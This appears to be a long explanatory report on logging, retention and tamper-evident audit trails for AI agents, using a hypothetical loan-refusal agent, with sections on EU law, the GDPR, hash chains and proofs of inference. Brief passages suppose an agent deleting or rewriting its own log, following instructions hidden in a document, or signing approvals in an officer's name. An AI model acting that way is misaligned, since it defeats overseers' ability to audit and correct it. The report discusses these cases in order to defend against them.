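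The 2026 amendments reduce this mismatch for some systems. The regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, gives the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include systems provided by certain financial institutions. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to keep the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. It has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, which is ten times the minimum period for keeping logs. A retention order doesn't help if the company deleted the data before the AI Office suspected an infringement.

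### When the duties begin

According to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, but postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and the duties of the companies involved. They include Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems such as the loan agent, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their connection with regulated products. According to the recitals, the delay was due to late standards and national authorities that were not yet in place.

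Mahale argues that this opened a gap of about sixteen months. Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation, was not postponed. He is right about the dates, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. In his account, people have had this right since then, but nobody yet has a duty to keep the records that could support an explanation.

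Article 86 covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the amending regulation postponed Section 1, which makes a system high-risk. An explanatory document on the Council of the EU's website says of the proposal that led to the amendment that no system counts as high-risk while Section 1 does not apply, so Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect. The adopted text postpones the same section. Mahale could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. But Annex III takes its legal effect from Article 6, which is in Section 1. Article 6 also exempts some of the listed systems, and nobody can apply those exemptions while it is on hold.

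The Council document isn't binding and a court could disagree with it, but its argument is stronger. The right to an explanation and the duty to log will most likely take practical effect on the same day. The same objection applies to the duty to investigate serious incidents, which Mahale also treats as already in force. He has a stronger case under data protection law, which already gives some people a right to an explanation, but he says he did not analyse that law.

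Article 111(2) leaves a longer-lasting gap. Under the amended text, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Once one unit of a given type and model is on the market, further units of the same design are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the developer releases the loan agent in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, the lender could keep refusing applicants for years without any duty to keep logs or to explain its decisions under Article 86. Few developers leave an agent unchanged for that long, and replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change, but a developer would have a motive to describe every update as minor.

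### The draft standards

The Act leaves technical detail to European standards. If a developer follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the developer has met the corresponding requirement. Developers would therefore look to the logging standard to find out what a log should contain.

In June 2025 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write a standard. Mahale found that the request's entire specification for logging is 32 words long and requires the standard to cover everything in Article 12. This refers the drafters back to the Act for detail that the Act leaves to the standard.

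Even so, CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026) gives about nine pages to record-keeping, which is longer than Article 12. Its contents list covers the choice of events to log, the need to keep reassessing that choice, storage and retention, protection of logs, and privacy. Separate headings cover events that may indicate a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, a substantial modification, or something the deployer should monitor. According to the introduction, the draft links its general requirements to "levels of traceability" and provides rules for determining exactly which events a developer must log.

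The public sample ends before the requirements, so it does not show what the levels of traceability are, who chooses between them, or whether any level requires logging the arguments of a tool call. Its headings would fit a log that records the whole refusal as one "event" or a log that records each step that led to it. Only the second kind of log would let a reader tell apart the lender's two explanations for the failed affordability check.

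The European draft also relies on an international draft standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *EU AI Act* (2025), published by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier version of the international draft. That version has three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The information to log includes error codes and severity, retries and fallbacks, times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identifiers. An annex gives a sample data structure, but the standard doesn't require a particular structure.

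This is a sensible list for diagnosing technical faults, but the loan agent had none. The affordability tool received two numbers, did its sum correctly and returned "fail", with no error code and no retry. If the final text resembles VDE's summary, a developer could follow it closely and still record very little about a wrong decision that involved no technical fault.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither standard was final. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and the European draft was out for comment by national bodies. Mahale reports that this consultation closed on 20 August 2026, and found no AI Act standard with a reference in the Official Journal. A developer designing its logs now has no official standard that would give it the presumption of compliance. Even so, adding a field now costs less than adding it in 2028 after discovering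 that the standard requires it.

### What other industries have to keep

Lawmakers have managed to be more specific elsewhere, usually after settling what they wanted the records to prove.

| Rules | What the organisation must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, credit systems | Automatically generated logs, with no list of contents | 6 months |
| US Regulation B, consumer credit | The application, other recorded information used to evaluate it, and any written notice and reasons sent to the applicant | 25 months after the notice |
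| California's employment rules | Personnel records, data that an automated decision system used or produced, and data used to customise it for the employer | 4 years |
| EU rules for high-frequency trading | Every order in a prescribed format, including the person or algorithm behind the investment decision | 5 years |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | When the system switched on or off, its requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious faults | Space for about 6 months' use, after which new entries overwrite the oldest |

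The vehicle recorder can be small because it only has to show whether the driver or the system was in control. It can't show why the car failed to brake. The trading rules prescribe both the fields to record and the accuracy of the clocks, so that a regulator can put orders from many firms into sequence. They also require a firm to identify the algorithm responsible for an order, but the identifier doesn't show why the algorithm placed it.

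Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. Although it long predates AI agents, it comes closer than the AI Act to what the applicant needs, because it covers recorded information that the lender used in evaluating her application. Under its official commentary, if a computerised system decides solely on the items someone enters into it, the lender may keep those items instead of the full written application.

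That concession made sense when a clerk typed in six numbers. An agent that reads payslips chooses which numbers to pass to the affordability tool, and those numbers decide the case. But Regulation B mainly requires lenders to keep information that has been recorded, so if the lender's software never saved the income figure, there may be nothing to keep.

The 25-month retention period also looks out of date. Applicants used to have two years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so lenders had to keep records for a month beyond that limit. In 2010 Congress extended the limit to five years but left the general retention period at 25 months. For nearly three years before the new limit expires, an applicant may have a valid claim against a lender that has lawfully destroyed the evidence.

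California's employment rules took effect in October 2025 and cover systems that screen CVs or rank candidates. The records they require include customisation data, so an employer who adjusts a hiring tool must keep evidence of the adjustment. A lender could usefully keep similar evidence for its own lending limits.

Other US state laws concern documents about a system more than logs of its decisions, and none of the three described here would preserve the record of an individual loan refusal. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as originally passed, required deployers to keep impact assessments and related records for at least three years after they last deployed the system. The legislature has since reopened the act, so a Colorado lender would need to check whether that period still applies. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models and requires them to keep, for five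 years, any information they redact from the safety documents they publish. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further. It required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, and the amended text sets the period that applies.

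### The duty to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, restricts the records an organisation can keep about people. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Under its storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no general retention period, so the lender has to choose one and be able to justify it.

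The AI Act does not override these rules. Its amended text leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specific provisions on bias detection and testing. The lender therefore can't justify keeping every payslip for ten years on the grounds that the agent is high-risk. Mahale's proposal raises the same problem, because it would keep run records for as long as the system's documentation. Ten years may suit instructions and version numbers, which needn't identify anyone, but it is very hard to justify for the bank details of people who never got a loan.

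Data minimisation can allow detailed logs where the purpose requires them, because the principle also requires data to be adequate. If a lender keeps records to answer complaints about refusals, a record without the applicant's income is inadequate, however private that figure may be. But the lender has to name that purpose in advance and can't then use the records to market credit cards.

An applicant can ask the lender to erase her data, but the right has exceptions. The lender may keep data that EU or member state law requires it to keep, or that it needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. A US retention rule therefore doesn't fit the first exception. The second is easy to abuse, since almost any record might help in some future lawsuit. A defensible policy would base the retention period on the time limit for a particular kind of claim and keep only the fields needed for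 that claim.

Deletion sometimes harms the person it is meant to protect. The GDPR also lets people ask an organisation to restrict the use of their data without erasing it, including when the organisation no longer needs the data but they need it for a legal claim. A loan applicant who suspects discrimination would be wise to ask for this before the lender's software deletes her file.

The stranger's debt on the applicant's credit file is personal data about someone who never dealt with the lender, and it is false about the applicant. But it may also be the only evidence of why the agent refused her. The lender should correct the live file and keep the old entry in the decision record, marked as wrong. The decision record is then accurate because it shows what the agent received.

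Companies that use sensitive data to test AI systems for discrimination must later delete that data. Under a new Article 4a of the AI Act, developers and, in some circumstances, deployers may exceptionally process sensitive data such as ethnicity if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A company should therefore save the test's method and results before deleting the data, so that it can still show later that it ran the test.

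### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

A copyright lawsuit has shown how abruptly a court can disrupt a deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of whether it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them, and the publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

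On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. It affected ordinary ChatGPT users and many business customers who used OpenAI's programming interface. According to OpenAI, it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

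A legal archive now held private conversations deleted by people who had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI, which had a commercial interest as well as a privacy argument, objected strongly. But the publishers also had a point, because a company that keeps deleting relevant evidence during a lawsuit can make a claim impossible to prove.

The continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI could go back to deleting most new conversations as usual, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts linked to the publishers.

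The dispute then moved from whether OpenAI had to keep the logs to which ones it had to disclose. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. She held that the other conversations were relevant too, partly because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. She refused to reconsider in December, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the court's restrictions on who could see the logs.

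The first order was so broad partly because nobody could tell in advance which conversations mattered. A lender is in a better position, because a complaint about one refusal has a trace identifier. If its software can suspend deletion for one trace, one version of the agent or one group of applicants, the lender can offer a court a narrow hold. If the software can only stop all deletion, the lender may have to do that. A European lender facing an American order would also have to reconcile it with the GDPR, which does not treat a foreign court's order as a legal obligation under EU law.

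### Reducing what the records reveal

The lender can reduce the conflict between its duties to keep and delete records by controlling who holds the content and in what form. The methods for doing this protect against different risks, and some destroy evidence.

Under a zero-retention contract, the company that runs the model agrees not to store inputs and outputs after it has returned an answer, apart from any exceptions in the contract. This keeps payslips out of the developer's systems and, in the ChatGPT dispute, kept some customers' data out of the preservation order. But the developer then can't help to reconstruct a decision. Since the AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under a company's control, the developer may lawfully have nothing to keep. Unless a lender that signs such a contract saves the content itself, no copy will exist.

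Redaction, which removes or replaces identifying details, works well in the copy that engineers use to find out why the service is slow, but badly in the copy kept as evidence. In the loan case, the credit bureau confused the applicant with a stranger of the same name. If software replaces every matching name with the same code, the stranger's debt will appear to belong to the applicant. Giving them different codes would require data showing that they are different people, which is the fact in dispute. The lender should redact the working copy and leave the evidence copy intact under tighter control. Even the redacted copy may remain personal data if the lender can connect it to an applicant, for example through a separate table that links codes to names.

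Tiered access limits what each person can see in the records. Engineers could see times, versions and errors for all decisions, but no content. Staff who handle complaints could open the full record of a case assigned to them. Searching thousands of full records, as an investigation into discrimination would require, could need a second person's approval. The software should log each time someone opens a record, because an employee browsing a neighbour's payslips is more likely than most of the attacks that security teams plan for.

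The last method deals with copies of a record that may remain on backup disks after the lender deletes it from its main database. The lender can't easily edit these disks, but it can encrypt each record with a separate key before saving it, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. This makes every copy unreadable at once. The US standards institute NIST recognises a version of this method, called cryptographic erase, as a way to clear storage devices.

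The keys take up little storage, less than 120 MB a year for 10,000 decisions a day at 32 bytes per key. Each application needs its own key, because with a shared key the lender could only delete all the records or none. Documents that are kept for less time than the rest of the record also need their own key.

Destroying a key works only if no copy of the key or the readable record survives. The lender's key store probably has backups too, and somebody may have exported the record to a spreadsheet. Today's encryption may also become breakable while the disks still exist. It is therefore safer to destroy the key first, which takes effect immediately, and let the ordinary backup cycle remove the encrypted data later.

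### A retention schedule for the loan

Suppose the lender does business in the United States and in an EU country where applicants have three years to bring a claim. A single retention period for both places would be either too short for American claims or hard to justify in Europe, so the lender's retention schedule needs a separate column for each. Both periods start on the day the lender notifies the applicant of the refusal.

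| Record | US applicant | EU applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Figures passed to each tool, results, recommendation, version numbers, the officer's actions, income shown on each payslip, debts counted | 5 years | 3 years |
| Application, scanned payslips, full credit file, text sent to and from the model | 25 months | 1 year |
| Token probabilities, timing and error data | 6 months | 6 months |
| Instructions, lending limits, test results, approvals | Until the last decision made under them expires | The same; the developer keeps its technical documentation for 10 years |
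| Sensitive data used to test for bias | Only if US law allows the lender to collect it | Until it has corrected the bias, or the set period ends if sooner |
| Anything covered by a complaint, investigation or court order | Until the matter ends | Until the matter ends |

Only some of these numbers come directly from law. The one-year period for European payslips rests on a judgement that most complaints will arrive within a year, and a lender whose customers complain later should choose a longer period. National credit or banking rules may also set a higher minimum. The lender should also keep a short log of deletions, with the date, the type of record and the rule applied, so that it can show that a missing file was deleted on schedule.

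If the lender notifies the American applicant of the refusal on 1 March 2028, her scanned payslips are due for deletion on 1 April 2030 and the core record on 1 March 2033. Her complaint three months after the refusal suspends both deletions. If the dispute ends in September 2030, the lender can delete the scans but keeps the core record until 2033.

If she had waited until 2031 to sue, the scans would already be gone. The core record would still list the three payslip amounts, along with the income and debt that the agent passed to the affordability tool. An investigator could no longer check those amounts against the original payslips, but could still tell whether the agent had counted the stranger's debt or overlooked two of the payslips.

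## Making records hard to falsify

The lender's record of the refusal is useful in 2031 only if nobody has changed it since 2028. The lender keeps that record on its own computers, and the record could incriminate the lender. If the agent used only one of three payslips, somebody at the lender could shift the blame to the credit bureau by editing two numbers in the log.

An agent that can run code and write files may also be able to change its own log, if it has access to the folder where the log is stored. It could delete entries while clearing disk space, or while following instructions hidden in a document.

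When people call a log "tamper-proof", they may have any of four properties in mind:

| Property | Meaning | How the loan record could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the record | An employee changes the income figure after the applicant complains |
| Completeness | The record leaves nothing out | The agent called the affordability tool twice, and the log contains one call |
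| Authenticity | The named writer really wrote the entry | The agent enters the confirmation through the loan officer's account |
| Truth | The entry matches what happened | The software logs an income of $1,800 but sends $1,400 to the tool |

Cryptography is very good at protecting the integrity of records and fairly good at protecting their authenticity, but it does much less to ensure that they are true and complete. Financial auditors already distinguish these last two properties. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that an international auditing standard treats whether recorded events occurred separately from whether the records cover every event.

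### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash, that identifies the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, required that the function be easy to compute and that nobody should be able to find two different inputs with the same hash. If the lender changes one digit of a record, the hash changes too, so anyone who kept the old hash can detect the edit without having seen the payslips.

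A hash conceals a long document well, but someone who has the hash of a short, predictable record, such as a monthly income, can try every plausible value until one produces the same hash. Software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

Haber and Stornetta wanted to prove when a document was written, and their model was the laboratory notebook, whose sewn-in, numbered pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. The digital equivalent is a hash chain. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th entry in the log and $H$ is the hash function, then

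$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

Each hash covers one entry and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose the agent overlooked the stranger's debt and used only the lowest payslip. Three months later, after the complaint, an employee edits the third entry to make it look as if the debt caused the refusal. The employee doesn't have to change the result, because both pairs of figures fail the affordability check.

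| Entry | Original content | Content after the edit | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application received | Same | h₁, matches |
| 2 | Credit file retrieved | Same | h₂, matches |
| 3 | Tool call: income $1,400, other debts $0, "fail" | Tool call: income $1,800, other debts $150, "fail" | **Differs from the stored h₃** |
| 4 | Agent recommends refusal | Same | Differs from the stored h₄ |
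| 5 | Officer confirms | Same | Differs from the stored h₅ |

An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the first mismatch at entry 3. But the employee can also recompute and replace every stored hash from entry 3 to the end of the log, which makes the chain consistent again. Three months of the lender's records come to about 180 GB, which an ordinary computer can hash in minutes.

This fraud would fail in Haber and Stornetta's scheme, where a time-stamping service runs one chain for many customers. Each customer's certificate contains data from the request before it, so a suspicious challenger can ask to see the next customer's certificate. Haber and Stornetta write that the only fraud left is to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A lender that builds a hash chain and keeps every link itself uses the same mathematics but loses much of the security,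 because no other customers hold certificates that a challenger could check.

In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with an intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log. The machine uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry. It then replaces the key with a hash of the key and destroys the old one:

$$A_{j+1} = H(A_j).$$

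An intruder who breaks in finds only the current key. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder can't recover earlier keys or forge earlier entries. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log.

The scheme also works against an agent that tries to rewrite its own history. It doesn't protect the applicant if the lender also runs the trusted machine, because the lender can then regenerate every key and forge any entry. Schneier and Kelsey add that no method can protect entries written after the intruder has taken control, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it.

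### Merkle trees

A hash chain is also slow to check. To prove that an old record belongs to the chain, the lender has to supply a hash for every later entry up to one that the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. Software hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, applied such trees to dating documents.

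Suppose the lender puts one million decision records, or 100 days' worth, into a tree. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, the tree needs 20 levels of pairing. To prove that the applicant's record is among them, the lender gives the regulator the record and the one hash that joins it at each level:

$$20 \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 640 \text{ bytes}.$$

The regulator hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 20 hashes, combines that result with the second, and so on to the top of the tree. The lender also has to indicate whether each hash goes on the left or the right. If the final hash equals the root the regulator already holds, the record was in the tree in exactly that form. The regulator learns nothing about the other 999,999 decisions, and doubling the number of records would add only one hash to the proof.

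In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log took 3 KB, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. They assumed that the log's owner was completely untrustworthy, so they also designed a short proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. The version of this proof in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, needs at most 21 hashes for a million records.

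Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of these trees. Websites identify themselves to browsers with certificates, and the system publishes those certificates in open logs so that the owner of a web address can notice one they never requested. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for the actions of AI agents, reports that Certificate Transparency now covers billions of certificates.

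Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest operator can still show different people different versions of a log. The lender could give the applicant's lawyer a valid proof from one tree and the regulator a valid proof from another. Crosby and Wallach propose that the people who receive roots compare them. They add that if the owner of a log knows nobody will check it, the log isn't tamper-evident, however good its data structure.

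### Publishing the root

If an outside party holds the root, the lender can't rebuild the tree without being caught. Engineers call this anchoring. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the root in a newspaper, because copies end up in many libraries and nobody can alter them all. The company Surety has used this scheme since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with that day's hash circled in the *New York Times*.

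A lender could also use a commercial time-stamping service, a transparency log or a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for the records of AI agents, but says the other methods may provide similar properties. It also says that people must still trust the operator if an append-only log is kept inside the operator's own domain. The independence of whoever holds the root therefore matters much more than the technology. Emailing the 32-byte root to the regulator every night would probably serve the lender as well as a blockchain.

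Anchoring leaves a period in which someone can still change the log undetected. If the agent called the affordability tool at 10:42 and the lender publishes a root at midnight, anyone with access has 13 hours and 18 minutes to alter the entry. Publishing every hour would cut that to 18 minutes. With either schedule, the lender's records would still reveal an edit that an employee made three months later in response to a complaint.

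Anchoring can also fail if the lender prepares two versions of its log, anchors both, and later produces whichever suits it. This might go unnoticed on a public blockchain, where anybody can post any number of hashes. The outside party should therefore accept only one root for each period and require proof that it extends the previous one.

Hash functions also become less secure as computers get faster and mathematicians find weaknesses. Bayer and colleagues recommend time-stamping the record and its old certificate together, using a stronger function, before the old function fails. This corrects Haber and Stornetta's first paper, which had suggested renewing the certificate alone. A certificate renewed that way would be worthless once someone could make two documents with the same hash under the old function.

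A lender can keep an append-only log and still meet its duty to erase personal data. Schneier and Kelsey's hash chain covers the encrypted entries, so the lender can make an entry unreadable by destroying its key, and every hash stays valid.

### What an intact log can hide

If the lender's software logs an income of $1,800 but sends $1,400 to the tool, the tree will preserve the false entry, and the cryptography may make people more inclined to believe it. If the software never logs an event, the tree will show no gap, because it contains only the entries put into it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

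Most of the remedies depend on who writes each record, where they write it and who else has a copy.

**Recording outside the agent's reach.** Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one can send each entry there as soon as it creates it, without their more elaborate scheme. Their scheme was meant for devices such as electronic wallets, which were often offline. A lending agent is online all day, so the simpler solution suits it better. The recording software around the agent should run under an account that the agent can't use, and send entries to storage that accepts additions but no changes. Cliff Stoll used an early version of this when he attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not delete the log. The agent then can't falsify the record of its tool calls, but the lender's own administrators might.

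**Signatures.** Each writer can sign its entries with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the tool supplier signs its results, the lender can't fake them. But a signature proves only that somebody used the key. If the officer's key sits on a server that the agent can reach, the agent can sign confirmations in the officer's name. Keeping keys separate is a large job because, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka, companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one.

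Numbering log entries in sequence makes deletions easier to spot. If the log jumps from entry 4,016 to entry 4,018, an auditor can see that 4,017 is missing. Numbering doesn't expose an event that never received a number, or entries missing from the end of the log. It works better if a separate system assigns the number early. For example, if a lender's website gives an applicant a number when she submits her application, she can later prove that there should be a record of it.

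**Records held by other parties.** In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log records that a user confirmed one email in the chat window. The mail gateway's log records that the email went out, but the authorisation server, which issues formal permissions, has no record of permission for it. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the claim. If the relevant part has been lost, Zhao's method treats the email as undecidable, however detailed the other two logs are.

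In the loan case, the supplier of the affordability tool would have a record of the $1,400 whatever the lender did to its own log. If the supplier stored the trace identifier, its record would settle whether the bureau or the agent was at fault. The lender could also compare the refusal letters it posted with the refusals in its log to find refusals that appear in only one of them.

Comparing the three logs in Zhao's case could expose an agent that invents approvals, but not a firm that edits all three, because they all belong to the same firm. Comparison also cannot find an action that bypassed every system that keeps a log. Schneier and Kelsey's "hash lattice" makes collusion harder by having separate machines write each other's latest hashes into their own logs. If the lender sent its latest hash with every request to the tool supplier, it could not rewrite earlier entries without the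 supplier's help.

**Making the log a condition of acting.** Certificate Transparency allows browsers to reject any certificate that lacks a signed receipt from a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. The lender could likewise program its letter system to send no refusal without a receipt from an outside log. This is probably the best available protection against decisions missing from the log, though the steps that led to a decision could still be missing.

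### Secure hardware and proofs of execution

A regulator may also want evidence that the lender ran the model it claims it ran. Some processors contain a protected area that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying that program, using a key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. The log can also be kept in protected memory. *Right to History* cites an older design, for groups of cooperating servers, that kept its log this way with an overhead of about 4%.

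People who rely on such hardware have to trust its manufacturer. Crosby and Wallach add that it must withstand an attacker with complete physical access to the machine, and a lender has that access to its own servers. The signed statement also covers only the program, not the facts it is given, so a protected program will process a stranger's debt as if it were the applicant's.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and the software generates a proof that this model produced a given output from a given input. Until recently, generating these proofs was too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a faster system, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token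 answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

Costs have since fallen a long way. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an openly downloadable model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs about 6.4 cents. These are the developer's own measurements, although the code is public.

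If each loan decision involved one run of that size, proving the lender's 10,000 daily decisions would cost $640 a day and keep about eleven graphics processors running around the clock. Each proof takes up 134.8 MiB, so the lender would also have to store 1.4 TB a day. It would be cheaper to save the exact inputs and random seeds, anchor them, and generate proofs only for disputed decisions. This should work because Sable's version of the model always gives the same output for the same input and seed.

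Sable gets that repeatability by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On a standard text, the two versions' top choices for the next token matched 86.3% of the time, so the lender would have to use the whole-number version for its actual decisions. The proofs also leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, and this lender would produce that many in two days, so for now the system suits openly available models.

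Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the model's weights and needs about 18.8 MB per request. By default it checks one token, and it doesn't check the model's random choices. It also accepts an answer that someone has cut short as valid. A hash chain has the same weakness when entries are missing from the end.

Lighter methods check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values in a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. It reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. The lighter method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB against 183 kB for zkLLM, and a small amount of cheating could presumably escape a single check because the proof reveals so little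 of the computation.

Any of these proofs could reveal that a developer had quietly substituted a cheaper model, but they wouldn't help much with the refused loan, where the dispute is over which figures the agent passed to the affordability tool. A proof could show that the stated model wrote "$1,400" after reading the application, but the tool supplier's log would show, at almost no cost, that the tool received that figure.

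### An audit trail in practice

The audit-trail design that Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 shows that a company could easily adopt much of this. Their small Python library stores technical events and approvals together in a hash-chained log. The library records the start and end of training, test results, dataset versions, and information about requests to the running model. Managers can add approvals or waivers with a command-line tool.

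Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for a high-risk sector could require an approval to appear before any entry that marks a deployment as complete. This is the design's best feature because it makes a missing approval visible, which gives some protection against omissions as well as edits.

There is little evidence that the library works. It comes with a short sample log produced by its own demonstration components. Ojewale and colleagues claim modest overhead but report no measurements, and no auditor or company tried the library. Their bank and hospital cases only describe what an investigator could look up.

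The prototype is also less secure than parts of the paper imply. Signatures and outside anchoring are options in the proposed design, but the prototype has neither. Its chain starts from a fixed, public value and uses no secret key, so anyone who can write to the file can edit an entry and rebuild everything after it. An auditor also cannot confirm that nobody has cut the log short by replaying an unanchored chain, although Ojewale and colleagues write that this is possible. If someone deletes the last 500 of 4,500 entries, the verifier will check the remaining 4,000, find no mismatch and report success.

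Without signatures, an approval in the manager's name also doesn't prove that the manager typed it. For each request to the model, the prototype stores hashes of the request and response, the time taken and sometimes a short preview, so the lender would still need to keep the full content elsewhere.

Most of these gaps are easy to close. Storing the latest hash every night where the log's operator can't alter it would reveal whether someone had rebuilt the chain or deleted entries from its end. Signing each approval would add a few dozen bytes. Ojewale and colleagues accept that even a sound trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

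## Finding out why the system behaved as it did

Suppose the lender's log is intact and shows that the agent entered an income of $1,400 and no other debts into the affordability tool, which returned "fail". The regulator knows the order of events and asks why the agent recommended refusal. That question has at least three reasonable meanings, and answering each requires a different record.

| What the question may mean | A possible answer in the loan case | Record needed |
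|---|---|---|
| Which step or input made the difference? | With the correct income, the agent would have recommended approval | Enough of the run to replay it with one thing changed |
| What reasoning did the model write? | It wrote that it would rely on the lowest payslip "to be cautious" | The full transcript, including reasoning that the developer may hide from customers |
| What computation took place inside the model? | Activity associated with unstable employment steered it towards the lowest figure | The model's weights and the exact text it received |

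These answers can all be true, but they can also conflict. For example, the model may have written about caution when another feature of the application determined which payslip it used.

An investigator can begin without running any model, because the affordability check is ordinary arithmetic. With the average income of $1,800, the limit would have been $540 and the $500 repayment would have passed, so the repayment failed the check because of the income figure used.

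The lender might object that the applicant would have failed anyway. If the agent had read everything properly, it would have used the $1,800 but also counted the $150 debt in her credit file, and $650 exceeds $540. She could reply that the debt belongs to a stranger. Both calculations are right, but they correct different errors. An investigator could correct only the agent's reading of the payslips, its reading of every document, or the credit file as well. The claim that the income caused the refusal therefore means little unless the investigator states what they changed and what they left alone.

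The arithmetic can't show why the agent used one payslip out of three, or whether it would have recommended approval after a "pass". Somebody has to run the model again to find that out.

### Why a rerun may not repeat the decision

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a language model uses when it chooses each token. Most commercial services can return different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable token and the output should therefore be the same every time.

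Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

A language model can answer the same request differently depending on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to batch size, the number of requests that the server handles together. Batch size affects how the software splits up long sums, which affects the rounding. If two possible tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Engineers often blame the many processor cores that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable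 order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

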